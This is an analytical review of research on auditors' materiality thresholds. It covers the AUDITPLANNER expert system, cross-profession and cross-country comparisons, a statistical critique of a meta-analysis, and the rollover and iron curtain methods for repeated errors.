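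Repeating cases in one sitting is likely to overstate stability, because participants can remember what they answered a few minutes earlier. Mao placed the repeated cases directly after the original ones. An auditor who judges a similar error a year later, with a different team and client, has much less to help them answer consistently.

### Expertise or a shared convention

In 1987, Ettenson and co-authors gave 32 cases to 21 auditors and 11 students. The auditors relied mainly on one fact. They were more consistent than the students and agreed more with one another. These results plausibly reflect expertise, since experts should know which fact matters and reach the same conclusion from it.

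But a shared convention would produce the same results. People taught to start from 5% of income will rely mainly on income, answer consistently, and agree with others who had the same training. Students who have not yet learned the rule will be less consistent, whether or not the rule reflects what matters to investors. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* gives the example of an astrologer, who can reason consistently and perhaps eloquently without predicting anything.

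Checking auditors' answers against correct ones would separate expertise from convention, but nobody has the correct answers. Bonner (1990) points out that many audit tasks lack objective criteria, and that experienced auditors' judgments have been used instead to set firms' policies and auditing standards. This practice assumes the expertise that firms would like to demonstrate. Bonner found that knowledge of the specific task helped experienced auditors both choose and weigh facts in one kind of risk assessment, but not in another, so experience in auditing does not automatically bring skill at every audit judgment.

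Auditors also have poor conditions for learning to judge materiality. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn from it. Waived adjustments normally stay private and few disputes reach a court, so an auditor who waives an adjustment will almost never find out whether investors would have cared.

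Auditors nevertheless seem confident in their materiality judgments. Steinbart reports that auditors in a 1979 study by Cushing, Searfoss and Randall were highly confident that their estimates of overall materiality were accurate. According to Mao, Estes and Reames found in 1988 that confidence rose with experience in outside auditing. Auditors would certainly have learned from that experience that their colleagues used similar thresholds, but without feedback, it is hard to see how they could have learned that those thresholds were accurate.

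Differences between audit firms are better evidence of convention. Morris and Nichols (1988) studied real audit opinions, as Frishkoff had, but looked at only one kind of accounting change, the treatment of interest as part of an asset's cost. Keeping the nature of the item the same removed a major source of variation. Brennan and Gray put the sample at 334 opinions. Nine published financial measures explained a significant part of the auditors' decisions about whether to mention the change as an exception. This is reassuring about consistency, but it also means that investors could have predicted many of the exceptions themselves.

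Consensus differed significantly among the Big Eight, the eight largest audit firms of the time. It was higher at firms with a more structured approach to auditing, which give staff more detailed instructions and leave less to individual judgment. With only eight firms to compare, the link could reflect some other difference between them, but it is what one would expect if auditors agree largely because they received the same instructions.

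How structured an audit firm is may also affect which errors are corrected. Brennan and Gray describe a 1991 study by Icerman and Hillison of 1,424 errors that auditors had found at 49 manufacturers. Larger errors were more likely to be corrected, and so were errors at the clients of more structured firms. Bernardi and Arnold later gave a simulated audit to 494 auditors from five of the largest firms and found that materiality estimates depended partly on the firm. An investor's interest in an error does not depend on which firm audits the company, so at least some of these auditors must have been following their firm's custom.

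The effect of experience in China fits the same explanation. Mao found that experienced auditors agreed with one another more than inexperienced ones did but were not significantly more stable, as would happen if auditors gradually picked up their colleagues' habits. However, the measure of stability was so noisy that it could easily have missed a real improvement, and the American auditors of 1987 were more consistent than the students.

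Boatsman and Robertson found that analysts, who use accounts rather than prepare or check them, judged materiality much as the audit partners did. This is some evidence against the idea that auditors had learned a rule unrelated to the needs of readers, because the analysts should then have disagreed with them more. Hines says that one of the study's four tests did show a difference between the groups, but that Boatsman considered it unimportant. However, the analysts may have learned the same 5% rule, which their own professional body had recommended to the FASB. The study also asked them how people *ought* to judge materiality and did not observe them investing money.

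Auditors do not apply the rule mechanically. Krogstad, Ettenson and Shanteau found that 66% of auditors used some information about the client's circumstances, and the partners in Moriarity and Barron's study relied less on income when it was close to zero. These adjustments are reasonable, but reasonable adjustments can also become custom within a profession.

It is hard to tell whether auditors have a good reason to consider the earnings trend or do so out of habit. Stringer calculated that if an investor forecasts next year's earnings by extending a straight-line trend based on N years, an error in the latest year changes the forecast by 4/N times the error. A $1.5 million error moves the forecast by $3 million if the investor uses two years, $2 million with three years and $1.2 million with five. Stringer concluded that people overemphasise trends, since the forecast changes by more than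 the error itself only when the trend covers two or three years. But Kinney, Burgstahler and Martin later found that small surprises can move prices sharply when earnings are predictable, which suggests that investors may care about a broken trend for other reasons. The auditors in Messier's study who gave weight to the trend could therefore have been right, even if they couldn't justify it.

On balance, shared convention is the better explanation for most of the agreement. It explains both the reliance on one benchmark and the differences between firms, and auditors had little opportunity to learn anything more accurate. The agreement can still be useful. Bernardi and Arnold cite research, including Firth's, showing that readers of accounts commonly expect every audit firm to apply the same materiality level to a given client. A convention can meet that expectation if the firms follow it,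 even if 5% is no better than 4% or 6%.

### What the invented cases left out

Most of the models came from cases with very little detail. Steinbart reproduces one that Hofstedt and Hughes used in 1977 to study a loss on a subsidiary. Its only figures are that the loss is 5% of operating income, 5% of the parent company's investments and 10% of the subsidiary's book value. Participants estimated the probability that they would disclose the loss as an extraordinary item. If a researcher supplies only financial ratios, the analysis can only find that financial ratios determine the answers. Apart from Boatsman and Robertson, the experimenters Steinbart reviewed mostly kept the nature of the item the same throughout, so they could not measure its influence.

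The participants wanted information they had not been given. The partners in Moriarity and Barron's study wanted to know the company's industry, who would receive the audit report and what problems had come up in earlier audits. All the accountants in Newton's study asked for more information, on subjects from the company's history to its previous materiality decisions.

Such details can change a threshold in practice. Bernardi and Arnold quote a story from Estes and Reames about a client that was notorious among its auditors for hiding unpaid invoices to make its finances look healthier to its bank. The audit firm generally used a lower threshold for this client than for others. An experimenter could not have predicted this from the usual ratios. Full case files would probably have made the experiments more realistic but might well have reduced consensus, because auditors can weigh each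 extra fact differently. The coefficients of 0.72 and 0.76 may therefore overstate how far auditors agree at work.

Holstrum and Messier (1982) reviewed the research on materiality and its implications for auditors. According to Steinbart, they concluded that comprehensive lessons for practice or policy were "difficult to decipher from the materiality research to date". Nobody had examined how an organisation's type or industry affected materiality judgments, or measured how sensitive those judgments were to the nature of the item. Stringer thought academic research had produced relatively little of use, partly because so much of it relied on hypothetical situations, and he wanted researchers to study investors' decisions instead.

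Steinbart had a different objection, that a regression can predict an auditor's answer without describing how the auditor reached it. Suppose a partner uses 5% of income for profitable companies but switches to total assets when income is close to zero. A regression across 30 companies would give income a large weight and assets a smaller one, as if the partner always blended the two. The equation might predict most of the partner's thresholds quite well but be badly wrong for companies near break-even, where the partner ignores income. Steinbart instead asked auditors for their rules and wrote them into a computer program, AUDITPLANNER.

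## 1984–1987: An expert system built from auditors' judgments

AUDITPLANNER recommended a figure for planning materiality based on an auditor's answers to questions about a client. Steinbart built it for a doctorate at Michigan State University in 1984 and later described it in an article, *The construction of a rule-based expert system* (1987). It was an early attempt to automate professional judgment about materiality, though Steinbart mainly wanted to explain how auditors reach their figures. Most researchers had studied how auditors evaluate errors they have already found, and Steinbart knew of only two earlier studies of planning materiality.

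### Rules, questions and certainty

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning on a narrow subject. By the early 1980s researchers had built them to diagnose infections, prospect for minerals and find faults in computers. A rule-based system stores the specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. One of AUDITPLANNER's rules was that if the readers of the accounts care mainly about current results and net income is above the break-even point, then the auditor should base materiality on net income. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to the case.

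Steinbart built AUDITPLANNER with EMYCIN, a general tool derived from a program for diagnosing blood infections. EMYCIN supplied the inference engine, so Steinbart could concentrate on the rules. The engine worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a materiality level, AUDITPLANNER needed a benchmark and a percentage. To choose the benchmark, it had to establish what the readers wanted, which depended on the client's type of organisation. The program asked the auditor questions along the way, and some rules existed only to prevent pointless ones. For example, it did not ask whether General Motors was a nonprofit organisation, because manufacturers never are. The auditor could type "why" to see the reason for a question, or "how" to see the rules behind a conclusion.

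Auditors plan with uncertain information, such as half-year figures. EMYCIN therefore attaches a certainty factor to each fact and each rule, from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). When a rule needs two facts, the program takes the lower of their factors, and when either fact will do, it takes the higher. It then multiplies the result by the rule's own factor. If two rules reach the same conclusion with certainties of 0.8 and 0.7, the second removes 70% of the doubt that the first left:

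0.8 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.94

This is sensible if the two rules draw on separate evidence. If both depend on the same assurance from the client's managers, 0.94 is too high.

### Choosing whose judgment to encode

EMYCIN could not handle conflicting rules from people who approached the judgment differently. Suppose one partner sets materiality at $1 million, based on a client's income, and another sets it at $3 million, based on the client's total assets. Averaging the two would give $2 million, a figure neither partner would use.

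Steinbart found plenty of evidence that auditors' rules would conflict. Pattillo had reported less consensus among auditors than among any other group in the survey, including bankers and analysts. In a 1979 study, Firth had found no consensus among auditors in about a third of the cases. When Mayper asked auditors in 1982 to judge weaknesses in companies' internal controls, consensus across firms was only 45%.

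Some of this disagreement may have been about disclosure rather than materiality. Several researchers had asked participants to decide in one step whether an item was material and how the company should disclose it, so two auditors who both considered a lawsuit material could still give different answers. But Messier had separated the two questions and still found a lack of consensus between auditors from the Big Eight and those from other firms.

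Choosing auditors from a single firm did not eliminate disagreement. In Moriarity and Barron's 1979 study of one large firm, only two of the five partners agreed with each other on a majority of the 30 companies. A sixth partner had refused to take part because of inexperience with this kind of judgment. Steinbart suspected that much of the disagreement came from the partners' backgrounds, since some had worked mainly with businesses and others with nonprofit organisations.

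Steinbart approached eleven audit firms with offices in Detroit, and ten shared their manuals' guidance on materiality, which differed considerably. Steinbart eventually worked with one partner at one firm. *Expert System dan Aplikasinya dalam Auditing* (Suryandari, 2001), an Indonesian account of the program, reports that Steinbart wanted a firm that regularly set a figure for planning materiality but left the amount to the individual auditor's judgment. A firm with a fixed formula would have had little judgment to study.

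Steinbart defended this choice by citing the psychologist and AI researcher Herbert Simon, who had argued that experts can solve the same problem well in different ways and that researchers should patiently describe each way, much as biologists describe species. This is a fair defence of a research project but a weaker basis for a tool that other auditors would use, because the program could not show them where another competent partner would have set a different level. The program also had gaps wherever the partner lacked experience.

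### From the type of client to a materiality level

Steinbart wrote the first version of the program from the firm's written guidance, and the partner tried it on real clients. Whenever the partner disagreed with its result, Steinbart found the rule responsible, asked the partner what was wrong with it and changed it. Suryandari reports that they were satisfied with the program after 20 clients, by which time it had 95 rules.

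To see how the rules worked, suppose that the company with income of $20 million is a manufacturer, that all its income comes from continuing operations, and that it has just hired the firm after a dispute with its previous auditors.

AUDITPLANNER first determines the type of entity. The company has no publicly traded shares or bonds, but its bank loan requires it to earn at least three times its interest costs. Under the firm's rules, a restrictive loan condition based on operating results is enough to make a client a "public entity". Without the loan, the company would probably count as private, unless it planned to sell securities to the public within two or three years.

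The program next infers what the readers of the accounts want. If the client is a public entity and there is no serious concern about its ability to pay its debts, the program assumes that the main outside readers are interested in current results. Suppose the auditor is 0.9 certain of the loan condition and 0.7 certain that the company can pay its debts. The rule needs both facts, so its conclusion about readers has the lower of the two certainties, 0.7. This number reflects only the auditor's doubts about the client, because the firm's partner gave the rule itself full certainty. No investor or lender helped write the rule.

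Because these readers care about results and the company is profitable, the benchmark is income from continuing operations. Suryandari gives the profitability condition as income "greater than zero", which even a barely profitable company would meet, but the program had separate rules for materiality levels that came out too small.

The percentage depends partly on risk to the auditor. AUDITPLANNER lowers it for a new client that has never had an audit or whose previous auditors left after a dispute. For example, if a dispute lowers the percentage from 5% to 4%, the program multiplies a benchmark of $20 million by 4% to get a materiality level of $800,000.

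In the last step, the program compares the materiality level with other figures, including the client's current assets, its shareholders' equity and the previous year's level. If the new level is too high and exceeds last year's, one rule sets it 20% above last year's. Suppose income rises to $26 million in the second year, the percentage returns to 5%, and the program classifies the resulting $1.3 million as too high. If $1.3 million also exceeds the first year's level, the rule replaces it with a level 20% above the first year's.

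| Step | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Type of entity | Public, because of the loan | Public, because of the loan |
| Readers' main interest | Current results | Current results |
| Benchmark | Income of $20 million | Income of $26 million |
| Percentage | 4% | 5% |
| Level before adjustment | $800,000 | $1.3 million |
| Final level | $800,000 | $960,000 |

The dispute with the old auditors still affects the second year's level, even though the percentage no longer reflects it. If income stayed at $26 million and the rule stayed the same, the level would rise to $1.15 million in the third year and reach $1.3 million only in the fourth. Raising the level gradually prevents a sudden drop in testing after one good year. But an investor reading the second year's accounts has no obvious reason to care what level the auditors used the year before.

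The firm used the final level to decide how precise its tests had to be, and therefore how many transactions to check. It also allowed for errors that, based on earlier audits, it expected to find and leave uncorrected.

The rules show effects that a regression would probably miss. For example, AUDITPLANNER treats every insurance company as a public entity, whoever owns it, because insurance regulators want to know about operating results. Steinbart pointed out that a client's industry is unlikely to be a statistically significant predictor of the final materiality level because so many other facts come between the two.

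The partner may not have reasoned in the order the program followed. Steinbart chose that order to make the questions easy to follow, and claimed only that the rules accurately reflected how the partner made each decision. The partner could also have invented some of the reasons afterwards. The repeated trials partly guarded against this, because the rules had to reproduce the partner's answers for real clients as well as sound plausible.

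### The test with six auditors

Steinbart tested the program with three managers and three seniors, who rank below managers, from the partner's firm. The managers had eight years of experience on average and the seniors four. They brought the working papers for 13 clients, including an insurance company, a restaurant, two trucking companies, a school district and a Boy Scout council. Steinbart had chosen a wide range, and some clients had features new to the program. Each auditor ran AUDITPLANNER on a client, compared the materiality level it recommended with the one used in the audit, and judged whether the recommendation was acceptable.

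The auditors accepted eight of the 13 recommendations. The program usually set a lower materiality level than they had, which would have meant more testing. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUDITPLANNER is competent | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| I would accept its recommendations | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| I would approach the judgment differently | 1 | 0 | 5 |
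| Its logic is easy to follow | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| I would want to use it as a decision aid | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| I would let subordinates use it as a decision aid | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the six said they approached the judgment the way the program did, but the group rejected more than a third of its answers. Steinbart reported that they disagreed mainly about the threshold and called these "defensible differences of opinion". Their disagreement resembles that of the two imaginary auditors, who gave every fact the same weight but had different cut-offs.

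The test is decent evidence that the rules represented the firm's general approach rather than one partner's habits. It was less suitable for measuring how good the recommendations were. The partner whose knowledge was in the program had written the office memo that recruited the six auditors, which may have made some of them reluctant to criticise the program. They also knew which answers came from the program and which materiality level the firm had used. Steinbart defended this openness by citing expert-systems specialists, who thought evaluators of an early version should see everything and try to make it fail.

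These results could not show whether the recommendations suited investors. Suppose AUDITPLANNER recommends $800,000 for a client and the auditor prefers $1.2 million. The better choice depends partly on whether an error of $1 million would matter to an investor, and the test included no investors. The auditors' preference for higher levels is particularly hard to interpret, because a higher level also makes an audit cheaper. The five rejected recommendations could all have been mistakes, or some could have been improvements. Steinbart acknowledged that no objective standard of materiality existed for testing either the program or a human expert.

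One advantage of the program was that it would always recommend the same materiality level given the same answers to its questions. But two auditors could still give different answers to the question of whether there was significant concern about a client's solvency, so the program removed only part of the disagreement between its users.

### What experience added to the rules

In *The Use of Rule-Based Expert Systems to Investigate the Effects of Experience*, Gal and Steinbart (1986) used early versions of AUDITPLANNER to study expertise. They compared the rules in audit firms' training manuals, which they took to represent a novice's knowledge, with the rules that remained after an experienced auditor had corrected them. They did the same with a second program, INTERNAL-CONTROL-ANALYZER, which evaluated a company's safeguards against errors and theft in sales and cash receipts.

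The corrected programs had several times as many rules as the originals. Many of the added rules were exceptions to general rules, like the one for insurance companies, and these exceptions did not appear in the training manual. Experienced auditors also narrowed existing rules. The manual behind the second program treated it as a problem if the same employee handled several stages of a sale, because that person could steal money and hide the theft in the records. The experienced auditor saw no problem if only a few employees did this work and somebody supervised them adequately. Gal and Steinbart concluded that a major effect of experience is the ability to recognise when a general rule does not apply.

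That is believable, but the method made it likely. The auditors started from general rules and objected when they disliked the program's answer, so most of what they contributed was bound to be corrections and exceptions. If experience had also taught them to notice suspicious figures that a novice would never think to enter, the comparison could easily have missed that skill. No novices took part either, and new auditors may know more or less than their training manuals contain.

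The exceptions give some support to the view that auditors have expertise as well as shared conventions. The reason for the insurance rule is that regulators want information about operating results, which a researcher could check by asking them. No comparable reason favors 5% of income over 4%. Experience seems to have helped auditors most in accounting for the kind of client and the needs of people who read its financial statements, while the six auditors disagreed with AUDITPLANNER mainly about the size of the threshold.

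Gal and Steinbart wanted researchers to build programs with different auditors, both within one firm and across firms, and compare the programs' rules. *Expert Systems and AI-Based Decision Support in Auditing*, by McCarthy, Denna and Gal, opens by saying that building another auditing expert system is no more research than writing a new payroll program. Audit firms still had practical reasons to build such systems. *PLANET* (Delisio, McGowan and Hamscher, 1994) reports that Price Waterhouse audit teams in offices around the world were by then trying out an expert system for assessing risk and choosing audit tests.

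## 1985–2011: Auditors, managers, lenders and judges compared

An auditor who waives an error may later have to defend that decision before a judge, and by then a bank may have lent money based on the uncorrected accounts. If judges and bankers use different materiality thresholds from auditors, an auditor can follow the profession's customs and still lose in court. Kneer, Reckers and colleagues (1985) reported in *Just how much should a financial statement really disclose?* that people who prepare accounts disagree about what is material, and so do people who use them.

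### Judges, lawyers and lenders

In 1987 Marianne Jennings, Dan Kneer and Philip Reckers published two experiments that compared auditors with people in other professions, including credit managers, who decide how much a company's customers may buy on credit.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56 judges, 90 lawyers, 121 auditors | 50 auditors, 55 bank officials, 46 credit managers, 50 financial analysts |
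| Subjects of the cases | A lawsuit, a gain on a sale, inventory, bribes | The same four, and the loss of a product line |
| Decisions | 1,068 | 1,005 |

Brennan and Gray report a lack of consensus in both studies. Vance later pooled the results with those of 40 other studies, and Vance's tables show roughly how far apart the groups were. For bribes, the seven groups' average thresholds ranged from 2% to 9% of net income. The bank officials and the credit managers each averaged at least 4% on every case.

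Vance puts the average for all bankers and credit managers at 10.76%, but this includes the bankers from Pattillo's survey, who averaged 5.3%. The 1987 lenders alone averaged about 12%. The judges and lawyers averaged somewhere between 7% and 8.4%. For the company with $15 million in net income, 12% is $1.8 million and 8% is $1.2 million, so a typical lender would let the $1.5 million error stand and a typical judge or lawyer would not. The comparison is rough because the lenders judged an extra case.

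Lenders may really be more tolerant than other readers. A bank gets the same repayment whether the borrower has a good year or a very good one, so it may not care much about a modest error in earnings. But it seems unlikely that bankers became twice as tolerant in the twelve years or so after Pattillo's survey, and a simpler explanation is that the studies used different cases.

The type of case affected the threshold. The same 468 people judged both bribes and lawsuits, so differences between professions or decades cannot explain the gap between their averages. Their average threshold for bribes was 4.3%. For lawsuits it must have been at least 6.8%, even if the two other studies that Vance counted under litigation supplied all the highest figures. This gap fits what Pattillo's participants had said about the importance of an item's nature.

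### Auditors in different countries

*The association between European materiality estimates and client integrity, national culture* (Arnold, Bernardi and Neidermeyer, 2001) compared 181 experienced auditors in Denmark, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. All worked for the Big Six, then the largest audit firms. Each auditor estimated materiality for a client whose integrity the firm had rated as high or low.

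Auditors set lower thresholds for the client with low integrity, which makes sense if they expect its managers to hide things. The evidence from the United States was weaker. Bernardi and Arnold had found that American auditors set lower thresholds for a low-integrity client than for one with no rating, but the difference between low- and high-integrity clients could easily have been due to chance.

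The European thresholds were higher in countries with more "uncertainty avoidance", a measure of how uncomfortable people in a culture are with ambiguity. They were also higher in countries with more litigation, which is surprising because fear of lawsuits should lower thresholds. But with only seven countries, other differences between them could produce either pattern.

In *Do European auditors' decisions reflect harmony?*, a later summary of seven articles about roughly 300 auditors, Arnold, Bernardi and Neidermeyer (2009) concluded that culture can lead auditors in different countries to apply the same standards quite differently. Local custom could have a similar effect. For example, British textbooks and audit manuals often gave 10% of pre-tax income as the materiality threshold, instead of the American 5%. For *Materiality Thresholds in Accounting and Auditing*, Chong (2000) interviewed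 12 British auditors and 14 other people, including finance directors, a banker and a lawyer, and 20 of the 26 agreed that 10% was the favourite yardstick.

Chong's question mentioned the 10% figure, which probably encouraged people to agree. When asked which threshold they would use themselves, only eight chose 10%. Five chose 5%, three chose a range of 5% to 10%, and three did not want a fixed criterion. People can therefore agree on what their profession usually does while differing on what they would do themselves.

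The interviewees agreed more about theft. All but one accepted 1% of the cash balance as a reasonable threshold for theft by employees, and 18 thought no threshold should apply to theft by directors. Chong suspected people had picked up the 10% figure from textbooks and manuals during their training, and worried that it might distract them from the nature of an item.

### Forty-two studies in one average

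Reviewers offered several explanations for the disagreement in this research. Iskandar (1996), in *Industry type*, suggested that experimenters had used companies from different industries, where different thresholds might be appropriate. Iskandar and Iselin (1999), in *A review of materiality research*, added auditors' personalities, the structure of their firms and the lack of a clear guideline. Messier, Martinov-Bennie and Eilifsen (2005), in *A review and integration of empirical research on materiality*, covered the work since 1982 and found that researchers had addressed many issues but several new and important areas needed study.

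Vance admired the 2005 review but also wanted to combine the numbers in a meta-analysis, a statistical study of other studies. Vance collected 42 American studies from 1954 to 2007, with 6,762 participants and 14,033 decisions, and converted every threshold to a percentage of net income.

Vance then divided the studies into 304 "cohorts", each consisting of one professional group judging one accounting issue in one study, such as the 46 credit managers judging bribes. Vance weighted each cohort's average threshold by the number of decisions. The averages ranged from 0.44% to about 54.6% of net income. The overall mean was 8.52% and the median 6.78%.

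Vance considered both figures far above the usual rules of thumb of 3% to 5%, and asked whether auditors were meeting investors' expectations. But the usual 5% applies to *pre-tax* income. For the company that earns $20 million before tax and $15 million after it, 5% of pre-tax income is $1 million, or 6.7% of net income, which is almost exactly the median. The typical decision therefore followed the rule of thumb quite closely, and a minority of very high thresholds pulled up the mean.

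The order of the professions also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median.

| Group | Decisions | Mean, % of net income | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, controllers and board members | 3,599 | 7.00% | 6.73% |
| Lawyers and judges | 661 | 7.66% | 8.60% |
| Investment bankers, analysts and others | 1,004 | 7.77% | 4.90% |
| Accounting professors and students | 622 | 9.16% | 10.00% |
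| Auditors | 7,528 | 9.18% | 7.07% |
| Bankers and credit managers | 619 | 10.76% | 11.00% |

The auditors' mean is more than two percentage points above the managers', but the two groups' medians are only a third of a point apart, so there is little evidence here that auditors are generally more lenient. The analysts' median of 4.90% is the lowest in the table, although their mean is close to that of lawyers and judges.

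The differences between accounting issues are larger.

| Issue | Decisions | Mean, % of net income | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes | 468 | 4.32% | 3.00% |
| Contingent liabilities | 91 | 5.90% | 4.86% |
| Falls in the value of assets | 3,902 | 7.82% | 6.81% |
| Expenses | 2,178 | 7.87% | 4.73% |
| Revenue and gains | 1,962 | 8.42% | 8.57% |
| Accounting changes and general | 4,295 | 8.91% | 6.20% |
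| Casualty losses, such as fire damage | 193 | 11.64% | 12.77% |
| Lawsuits | 661 | 12.55% | 10.00% |
| Write-offs of bond premiums | 202 | 13.52% | 15.32% |
| Leases | 81 | 15.20% | 14.46% |

Vance suggested that people set lower thresholds when an item's effect on income is straightforward, and leases and bond premiums are more complicated than ordinary expenses. But most of the decisions about bond premiums and casualty losses came from Woolsey's 1954 questionnaires, and most of the rest came from Dyer's revision of them. Woolsey's respondents averaged 15.12% across all their cases, so the high thresholds may have more to do with the questionnaires than with the issues. The result for bribes is more reliable because the same people also judged lawsuits.

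The same problem affects comparisons over time. The mean was 15.12% in the 1950s, 7.42% in the 1970s, 10.76% in the 1980s, 9.12% in the 1990s and 6.57% in the 2000s. Vance saw signs that thresholds were getting stricter but warned that the pattern might be cyclical. It might also reflect who was doing the research, since Woolsey supplied all the decisions from the 1950s, and the two experiments by Jennings, Kneer and Reckers supplied 64% of those from the 1980s.

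### Errors in the statistics

Vance reported no statistically significant differences between the professions, or between experiments and historical records, but the test behind these conclusions was wrong. To calculate a "90% confidence interval", Vance ranked all 14,033 decisions by threshold and took the 702nd and the 13,331st, which gave a range of 1.47% to 21.66%. That range holds the middle 90% of decisions, and it stays about as wide however many people researchers ask. A confidence interval for a mean would narrow as they collected more data, as Dyer's did.

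Two groups can have clearly different means even when their ranges overlap heavily. Men are taller than women on average, for example, although their heights overlap a great deal. Overlap between auditors' and managers' thresholds is therefore no evidence that their means are equal.

Vance did report significant differences between some issues, apparently when the mean for one fell outside the range for the other. The result of that test can depend on which issue's range is used. The mean for lawsuits (12.55%) is outside the range for bribes (2% to 9%), but the mean for bribes (4.32%) is inside the range for lawsuits (4% to 22.33%).

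Vance also tested whether the cohorts were similar enough to combine. The test adds up the squared differences between each cohort's average *T* and the overall average *T̄*, with a weight *w* for each cohort:

Q = Σ w(T − T̄)²

A large Q means the cohorts differ more than chance would explain. With 304 cohorts, the usual cut-off is about 345. Vance calculated a Q of 52.42 and concluded that there was no need to drop any cohorts.

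Each cohort's weight should be the inverse of the variance of its average, so that more precise averages count for more. Vance used the number of decisions instead, which makes the result depend on the units. Q is 52.42 if a 5% threshold is written as 0.05, but 524,200 if it is written as 5, which is more than 1,500 times the cut-off.

A rough correction is to divide 52.42 by the variance of individual thresholds within a cohort. For the cohorts to pass the test, these thresholds would need a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points, which is implausibly large when the average is 8.52%. The cohorts almost certainly differ by much more than chance would explain, so combining them was less safe than Vance thought.

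Weighting by decisions also gives some people much more influence than others. Boatsman and Robertson's 18 audit partners judged 30 cases each, so they count as 540 decisions, while Pattillo's 684 participants count as 684. Vance's figures imply an average of about 4% for those 540 decisions. This matches Boatsman and Robertson's 4% rule for all their participants, so hundreds of supposed decisions seem to be the same number repeated.

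The overall mean fell only to 8.16% when Vance removed the 500 highest and 500 lowest thresholds, so it is not the result of a few extreme values. But because it combines such different cases, it depends mostly on which studies researchers happened to do, and an auditor would have little reason to adopt it as a threshold.

### Experiments and real accounts

The mean threshold was 7.52% in experiments and 11.76% in historical records such as published accounts and audit files. The medians, 6.74% and 10.58%, are almost as far apart. Vance wondered whether participants give the answers they think experimenters want, and are more lenient when a real client is pressing them. If so, experiments make professionals look stricter than they are.

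Vance had to estimate the threshold for some of the historical studies, because a published report shows whether someone treated an item as material but not what threshold they used. Suppose that ten companies have items between 2% and 12% of income and treat eight of them as material. Vance's method puts the threshold two-tenths of the way up the range, at 4%. If the items had ranged from 2% to 22% and the companies had still treated eight as material, the method would give 6%. Part of the difference between experiments and records could therefore reflect the size of the items that companies happened to have.

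The historical studies and the experiments also covered different accounting issues. Many of the historical studies looked at whether auditors mentioned a change of accounting method in their opinions, while experimenters often asked about inventory or unpaid bills. For a fair comparison, experimenters would need to give auditors the same items that other auditors had faced in practice.

Some independent evidence suggests that people are more lenient in practice. Brennan and Gray describe a 2002 study in which Gleason and Mills examined whether companies disclosed tax claims they might have to pay. Companies often failed to disclose claims above 5% of income or assets, although they were more likely to disclose larger ones. Companies in industries with frequent lawsuits disclosed more, which suggests that managers responded to the consequences for themselves. Vance excluded this study because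 Gleason and Mills estimated companies' income instead of using actual figures.

Vance also found that thresholds differed between general and specific questions. The mean threshold was 6.23% when people set materiality in general or the type of decision was unclear, 9.05% when they decided whether to record an item that would change income, and 9.02% when they decided how to disclose or classify an item. People may be stricter in principle than when they have a particular item in front of them. However, different people answered the different kinds of question, so the gap could also reflect differences between the groups.

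### Different cases or different judges

The thresholds in Vance's meta-analysis range from 0.44% to 54.6%, but except in the few cohorts with a single decision, this spread cannot include any disagreement between colleagues judging the same case. Vance used only the average of each cohort and assigned it to everyone in the cohort. If half of a group of auditors chose 2% and the other half 12%, Vance would have entered all of them at 7%.

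Although the test is faulty, dividing its Q by the number of decisions gives the variance of the cohort averages. Their standard deviation is √(52.42 / 14,033) = 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points. Vance's subgroup means show how much of this variance is associated with each difference between the cohorts.

| Difference between cohorts | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Profession | 3% |
| Accounting issue | 6% |
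| Experiment or historical record | 9% |
| Decade | 11% |

These shares overlap. For example, the 1950s studies also supplied most of the decisions on bond premiums. Together they probably leave most of the variance unexplained. That remaining variance could come from the details of the cases, the wording of the questions, Vance's methods for converting the answers, or differences between the people in each study. Profession accounts for very little, though this could be misleading if some professions happened to get cases that called for higher thresholds.

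To measure disagreement between people, researchers have to give them the same case, as Bernardi and Arnold did with their simulated audit. The company had pre-tax income of $4.24 million, and the auditors said how large an inventory error would have to be to count as material. Their average answer was $207,000, or 4.9% of pre-tax income, with a standard deviation of $109,000. Two auditors picked at random would typically differ by about $120,000, more than half the average threshold.

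That standard deviation is about 2.6% of pre-tax income, or 3.4% of net income at a 25% tax rate. If auditors disagreed this much on every case, disagreement over the same case would account for roughly a quarter of the total variance, and differences between cohorts for the rest. This is a crude estimate from one inventory case, in which the auditors chose from bands mostly $50,000 wide and some had different information about the client's integrity. But it suggests that Vance's range mostly reflects how varied the studies were rather than how much auditors disagree about the same accounts.

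Auditors still disagreed substantially over a single set of accounts. The ten customary formulas that Bernardi and Arnold checked gave thresholds from $122,000 to $318,000 for this company, so auditors could differ by almost $200,000 just by following different formulas. The average answer was $162,000 at the strictest of the five firms and $255,000 at the most lenient. A typical auditor at the strictest firm would therefore consider a $200,000 inventory error material, while one at the most lenient firm would not.

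## 1991–2018: Experiments on framing and client pressure

Auditors from different firms may disagree about an error because of their training, but a single auditor can also judge the same error differently depending on how a worksheet presents it or how strongly the client objects to correcting it. Researchers tested both influences by keeping the error the same and varying the presentation or the client pressure.

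### Rollover and iron curtain

Many errors repeat from year to year. Suppose a company overestimates its future repair bills by $10 million every year. Each year's expenses are $10 million too high, and the excess liability on its balance sheet grows by the same amount. Under the rollover method, an auditor counts only the error that arose in the current year. Under the iron curtain method, the auditor counts the whole error on the balance sheet at year-end, including amounts from earlier years.

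Brennan and Gray give the example of a company for which errors of $30 million or more are material. The company overstates its expenses by $10 million in each of three years, then reverses the whole $30 million in the fourth, which raises that year's income. Accountants call a hidden store of profit like this a cookie jar reserve.

| Year | What the company does | Rollover | Iron curtain |
|---|---|---|---|
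| 1 | Overstates expenses by $10 million | $10 million, immaterial | $10 million, immaterial |
| 2 | Overstates expenses by $10 million | $10 million, immaterial | $20 million, immaterial |
| 3 | Overstates expenses by $10 million | $10 million, immaterial | $30 million, material |
| 4 | Adds $30 million back to income | $30 million, material | Zero, no error |

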